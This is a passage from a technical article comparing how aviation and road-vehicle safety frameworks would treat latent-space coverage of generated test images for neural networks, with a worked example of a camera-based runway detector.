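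For latent testing, this guidance suggests treating the generated images and the coverage score separately. People can check every image and label, so they can confirm a failure without trusting the generator. But checking the images can't confirm that the test set is complete, so a developer who relies on 100% latent coverage to decide when to stop testing would probably have to qualify the generator, the encoder if there is one, and the program that counts the cells.

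When the generator is used for training, bad images can introduce errors into the network. Conventional aviation software rules are generally stricter about tools that can introduce errors than about tools that can only fail to reveal them, such as a generator used only for testing. Issue 02 requires developers to state how far they rely on the training environment, which might include a generator that supplies training images, and to qualify that environment accordingly.

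EASA also requires version control for the data sets and the tools that transform them, and a reproducible way to trace each data set back to its sources. For latent tests, developers would presumably have to keep the latent codes, the generator's weights and its training data.

### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when no component has failed, such as a camera system misreading a shadow. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Latent sampling may reveal hazardous scenarios that nobody had listed, but it can't show how many remain outside the generator's range.

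ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and covers the safety of both the data sets and the network. A related draft, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical systems.

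UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is based on a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. Developers can choose their methods but have to justify them. They could include coverage of the cells in a latent space in the argument, and an assessor could then ask why covering those cells makes the vehicle safer.

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles address virtual tests most directly. Manufacturers may use such tests as evidence if they show that their simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real measurements, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what expertise users need, and whether the tools suit the purpose. It also takes into account how much the safety decision depends on the simulated results. United Nations guidance on automated driving uses a similar framework.

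These EU criteria apply to virtual tests in general and don't require latent cells. Latent coverage might help meet the first criterion by showing the range of images in the tests, but it doesn't help establish accuracy, which requires a comparison with physical tests. The rules concern the evidence for approval, so they don't govern whether developers may train a network on generated images.

### A runway detector with full latent coverage

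Suppose a developer has built a runway detector like the visual landing system that EASA examined with the Swiss company Daedalean. That system uses one nose-mounted camera to guide small aircraft to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. It only advises the pilot, but EASA assumes its errors could still contribute to hazardous failures.

The developer trains a VAE with eight useful latent dimensions, divides each into 20 intervals, and covers all 448,000 three-way combinations. The detector passes every test, and people confirm all the images and labels.

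EASA would probably first ask which operating conditions the tests include. For Daedalean's system, it lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. If each of these eight parameters were divided into five intervals, the developer would have to account for 700 pairs of intervals from different parameters. Some pairs are impossible, such as certain combinations of altitude and glide slope, and the developer would need to justify leaving them out.

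Suppose that all the training flights in light rain took place around midday. The VAE has learned light rain only under a high sun, so its tests include light rain in only one of the five time intervals, and four of the 700 pairs are missing. Pair coverage is still 99.4%, so the developer should list the missing pairs as well as report the percentage. The latent score stays at 100% and does not show that light rain in the early morning is untested.

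The generated images would also have to match the real input. Daedalean's detector receives colour images of 512 by 512 pixels from a specific camera, and EASA lists the use of different cameras in design and operation as a source of error. The detector's images have 512 times as many pixels as the runway images in the CIT4DNN experiments.

EASA also asks for tests in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, tests outside the training distribution, and tests of the network connected to its actual sensors. Generated images sent directly to the network can't replace the sensor tests, because they bypass the lens, the exposure control and the camera's processing.

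The table lists what the developer would probably still need under each framework. The last column is inference, because none of the documents discusses this case. For the road-vehicle documents, that column applies their approach to an aircraft system, which they don't govern.

| Framework | Status | What the developer would probably still need |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Published guidance, not binding by itself | Coverage of named conditions, an independent and mainly real test set, and tests with the camera |
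| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Evidence that all data sets represent the intended conditions |
| MLEAP Consortium | Research report | Several completeness checks and an expert's interpretation of them |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Unsettled until publication |
| FAA roadmap | Published strategy | A plan agreed with the FAA, probably including flight tests |
| ISO 21448 | Published standard | An argument about hazardous scenarios that the generator can't produce |
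| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification | A safety analysis of the real and generated data sets |
| UL 4600 | Published standard | A reasoned link between latent cells and safety |
| EU rules on virtual tests | Binding for the automated vehicles they cover | A comparison of generated results with physical tests |

Any FAA assessment will probably include flight tests, because the FAA has already evaluated Daedalean's system that way. It compared the system's outputs with satellite positioning and, where available, the airport's radio landing guidance. The developer could usefully run similar tests, since real approaches test the camera and detector together and provide reference positions without hand-labelling each image.

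### Supplement or substitute

EASA's guidance treats synthetic tests for a camera system as a supplement. The argument for relying on them more heavily is strongest where real data are dangerous or very slow to collect, as with hundreds of approaches towards a runway with a lorry on it. Generated data can also be more informative than a small real sample, as Ibrahim and colleagues found for rare groups of patients. EASA's exception for surrogate models shows that it doesn't object to fully synthetic test sets in principle.

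The disagreement is largely about whether developers can validate a generator once and then use it for many networks. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* assumes that its airspace simulator can be assured separately from the AI agents that use it. However, according to the paper, an agent and the simulator may need a separate assurance case if they operate as one system, and it is unclear how to separate the accuracy of synthetic data from the agents trained on them.

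For camera images, the assumption looks weak. One runway detector may rely on the painted markings at the start of the runway and another on the runway's edges. A generator that blurs the markings but draws the edges correctly could be adequate for testing the second detector but misleading for the first. Developers would have to compare results on real and generated images again for each new detector, in every condition where they want to rely on the generator.
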